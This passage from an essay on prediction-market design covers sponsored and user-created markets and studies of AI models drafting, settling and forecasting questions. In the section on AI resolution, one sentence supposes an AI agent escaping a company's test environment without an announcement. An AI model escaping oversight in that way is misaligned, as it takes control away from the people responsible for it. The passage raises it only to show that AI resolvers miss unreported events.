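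The opening price was $12,000 / $3,000,000, or 0.4%. A trading firm charged this price for insurance, so it includes a profit margin. If the true chance was 0.2%, half of the price was margin. Other institutions could correct the price only if they chose to trade such a narrow contract.

Requests like these solve the problem of who pays for a market on an unlikely event. A company that depends on an AI supplier could buy protection against a long outage, and the price would give others a rough idea of the risk. Kalshi told Roberts that it was discussing similar flight contracts with freight and energy companies. But because of the refund clause, the price doesn't reflect the risk of deliberate attacks. A contract on AI-assisted cyberattacks would need much the same clause to be safe, and that clause would exclude the attacks the contract was meant to forecast.

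In early 2026, Polymarket began letting users fund markets, though they still could not create them. According to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, anyone can add a reward to any existing market. The money pays traders to keep offers open close to the current price, so that others can make large trades without moving the price much. A sponsor might add $100 over five days and can't take it back. Previously, Polymarket's staff decided which markets received rewards.

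Van Haaster warns that traders may not realise they are betting against a sponsor who knows more than they do about a niche subject. Sponsors also depend on staff to list the questions they care about. According to the blog It's Not Gambling, a senior intern at Polymarket wrote that "permissionless market deployment and creator fees" would come next. The blog gave this a 15% chance by the end of 2026 outside the United States and less than 5% inside, where an exchange must certify each contract.

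### Scott Alexander's ideal market

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wants an exchange that goes further than any of these. It would use real money, be legal and easy to use in the United States, and let users write and settle their own questions. Questions could be subjective, and their authors would receive a share of the trading.

Alexander had long hoped for big, legal prediction markets, and by January 2026 they existed. Monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions, but he didn't feel that society had changed much. One possible reason was that the exchanges neglected the questions people argue about most. If authors could list their own questions, someone who cares about such a question would list it, and she would earn a share of the trading for writing clear rules, answering queries and finding traders. Letting her settle the question would also allow questions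 on subjects that no official source covers.

Alexander says no company has taken up the idea. Manifold told him that Polymarket and Kalshi already dominated real-money trading and that it had other plans. He still thinks somebody could make a billion dollars from the idea.

A serious objection to letting authors settle real-money markets is that they can cheat. Suppose an author earns 1% of trading volume, or $1,000 on a market with $100,000 of trading. If she has secretly bought 10,000 "no" shares at $0.20, she loses $2,000 by truthfully declaring "yes", while a false "no" would earn her $8,000. Honesty pays only if cheating would cost her at least $10,000 in future fees, the income from ten more markets of that size. A popular author may have that much to lose, but a newcomer doesn't. A site could limit how much people can bet in a new author's markets and raise the limit as her record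 grows. Unlike Augur's validity bond, this protection would grow with the money at stake.

The question author's share also rewards trading volume rather than usefulness, so a question about a football match earns its author more than one that would change a minister's mind. It's Not Gambling predicts that most user-created markets will be spam, but says the experimental ones on Manifold are valuable and could help people insure against unusual risks.

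Letting users create questions would remove only some of the obstacles that keep Alexander's favourite questions off the exchanges. It would help with subjects that are hard to settle, but traders would still have to wait years to learn whether scaling up today's AI methods will lead to AGI.

Questions that depend on another event have a different problem, which Alexander illustrates with an election. Suppose growth will be three points higher under the Democrats whatever else happens. There is also a 25% chance that someone strikes oil, which would raise growth by five points under either party and make a Republican win much more likely. Markets on growth under each party would then show a gap of only about 1.4 points rather than three, because traders would think an oil strike more likely if the Republicans won.

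His remedy is to add a second pair of markets on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. By then traders will know about the oil, and in his example the second pair gives the correct gap of three points. However, this requires four markets instead of two, and neglected questions already have too few traders.

### AI that writes and screens questions

Language models can now do much of a curator's work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research agents. It started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, plus the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large American companies. AI agents searched the web and drafted up to seven questions from each text, and other agents added precise resolution criteria.

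Separate agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, whether it was ambiguous, and whether another AI could settle it. A question had to get the top grade on all three. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 drafts were left. The process took less than a week and produced more than three times as many questions as RAND's forecasting site published in its lifetime.

A professional forecaster carefully settled a random 100 of the questions and found three that should have been annulled. The researchers used this to estimate that about 3.9% of all the questions were defective, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. The plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. The AI-written questions also ran for at most three months, which left less time for unexpected events to cause problems with the wording. Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions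 and rated 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

Alexander reports a proposal to have AI write the rules for exchange markets. A model could list pages of unlikely cases that would bore a human writer, though he expects that a model will eventually make something up.

A well-worded question can still be uninformative. Dai and colleagues tested whether AI could find good indicators for 293 Polymarket markets. Eight models each received up to ten news articles about a market and wrote one question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. Once an AI judge had found the date that question resolved, the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before with its average in the 24 hours after. A large change suggested that the question was informative.

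The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question. Picking a random moment in the same period would have scored 0.007, because prices move all the time, and picking the moment of the biggest move with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Scores correlated closely with the models' general ability, so the much stronger models released since would probably do better.

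Small differences in wording had large effects. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and the question scored 0.002.

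AI-written questions also reflect the topics of their source material. FutureSearch's system worked from the news, so its questions were mostly about regulation, politics, markets and wars. The system in Hillebrandt's *Paper-to-Forecast* (2026) starts from research papers instead and scores each draft question for importance, tractability and neglectedness before forecasting it, which could produce questions about risks that journalists ignore.

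Models can also write very large numbers of questions on narrow subjects. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote questions about the results of economics studies from the plans researchers had registered in advance, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. They produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, or about 360 per paper. Many of these must overlap, but no human crowd would have answered them.

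### AI that settles questions

FutureSearch also had AI agents settle the questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie if they disagreed. Checked against the professional's 100 answers, the system gave two wrong results and settled two questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at about 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. In the earlier example, the same 2% rate of wrong results tripled the value of a share in a 1% risk. This level of accuracy is therefore good enough for scoring forecasters on ordinary questions, but not for questions about rare disasters unless a person checks every "yes".

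The professional needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, so settling all 1,499 that way would take about 325 hours. The three agents disagreed on 131 of them, and a person who checked only those would need about 28 hours. The same approach would cut the work of settling the 110 or so questions that Manifold's users create each day from about 24 hours to two, but agents could not look up the answers to personal questions, such as whether somebody went to the gym.

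Agents can agree on a wrong answer. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. They also had trouble confirming that something had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but an agent that finds no report of an obscure entry on a sanctions list may have failed to search the list. Similarly, if an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and the company didn't announce it, a question about the escape would be resolved as "no".

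### Forecasts where no crowd will come

Alexander's alternative to his ideal exchange is to let AI do the forecasting. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that once models match the best human forecasters, they can forecast a question for pennies. Sites could then run play-money markets for AI traders, and people could trust the prices. He cites an FRI trend line that pointed to AI matching the top humans by late 2026.

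AI forecasters would help most with questions that attract few others. A market on bird flu with eight traders could have a researched estimate within minutes of opening. The question's author could also open the market at the AI's estimate instead of the default 50%, which would spare the first traders the cost of moving the price.

On FutureSearch's questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. Since 29.2% of the questions ended in "yes", forecasting 29.2% every time would have scored about 0.207. The models therefore had skill, and more capable models scored better, but no human crowd answered the same questions. On the 293 Polymarket questions, the market's median price scored 0.116 and the best model 0.195. The models in that test could not search the web, and they forecast from a fixed date. In any case, without an AI forecast, a neglected question would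 get forecasts from only a dozen passing traders or from nobody.

The models in the FutureSearch study overestimated how often events would happen. Their average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, at least eight points too high. This bias would matter much more on a list of unlikely disasters, where it could make every risk look urgent. Researchers could correct it using past questions, but few questions about rare disasters have resolved "yes", so they could not be sure that the correction worked for low probabilities.

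Running many AI forecasters doesn't produce a crowd in the usual sense, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. In FutureSearch's resolver, the two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third agent, whose instructions differed, on about 100. A site would get more information from a few different models with different instructions than from a thousand copies of one.

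Smaller questions can help AI forecasters too. For 500 of the questions, FutureSearch had an agent write three to five subquestions, researched and forecast those, and gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. FutureSearch repeatedly resampled the questions to check how much of the gain could be luck, and the forecasts made with subquestions scored better in about 94% of the samples. Some of the gain may come from the extra research, part of which was done two days after the original research.

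### Which bottleneck each design removes

| Design | Bottleneck it removes | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | Thinking of informative questions | Staff time; willing forecasters |
| Voted templates | Approval of each question | The size of the stake; new kinds of question |
| Markets on request | Money for an unlikely event | Clients with something to insure; refund clauses |
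| User-sponsored rewards | Money for trading on a listed question | Staff choice of questions |
| User-created real-money markets | Approval; subjects without an official source | Law; dishonest authors; long waits |
| AI writing and screening | Staff time for drafting and review | Subjects found in the source texts |
| AI resolution | Staff time for settling | Events that nobody reports |
| AI forecasters | Lack of a crowd | Untested accuracy on rare events |

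Of these designs, only FRI's, with its $1,000 prizes, pays people for asking informative questions. A platform could adapt the method of Dai and colleagues and reward authors according to how far a larger market moves when their question settles. But market prices are so noisy that the platform could learn little about an author from a single question. Judging by the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's scores, an author as good as that model would need about 360 settled questions before the platform could reliably distinguish her from someone who picked dates at random. She could also cheat by trading in the larger market on the day her question settles. The method works only where a busy larger market exists, so a panel of forecasters would still have to judge questions on neglected risks, as FRI's did.
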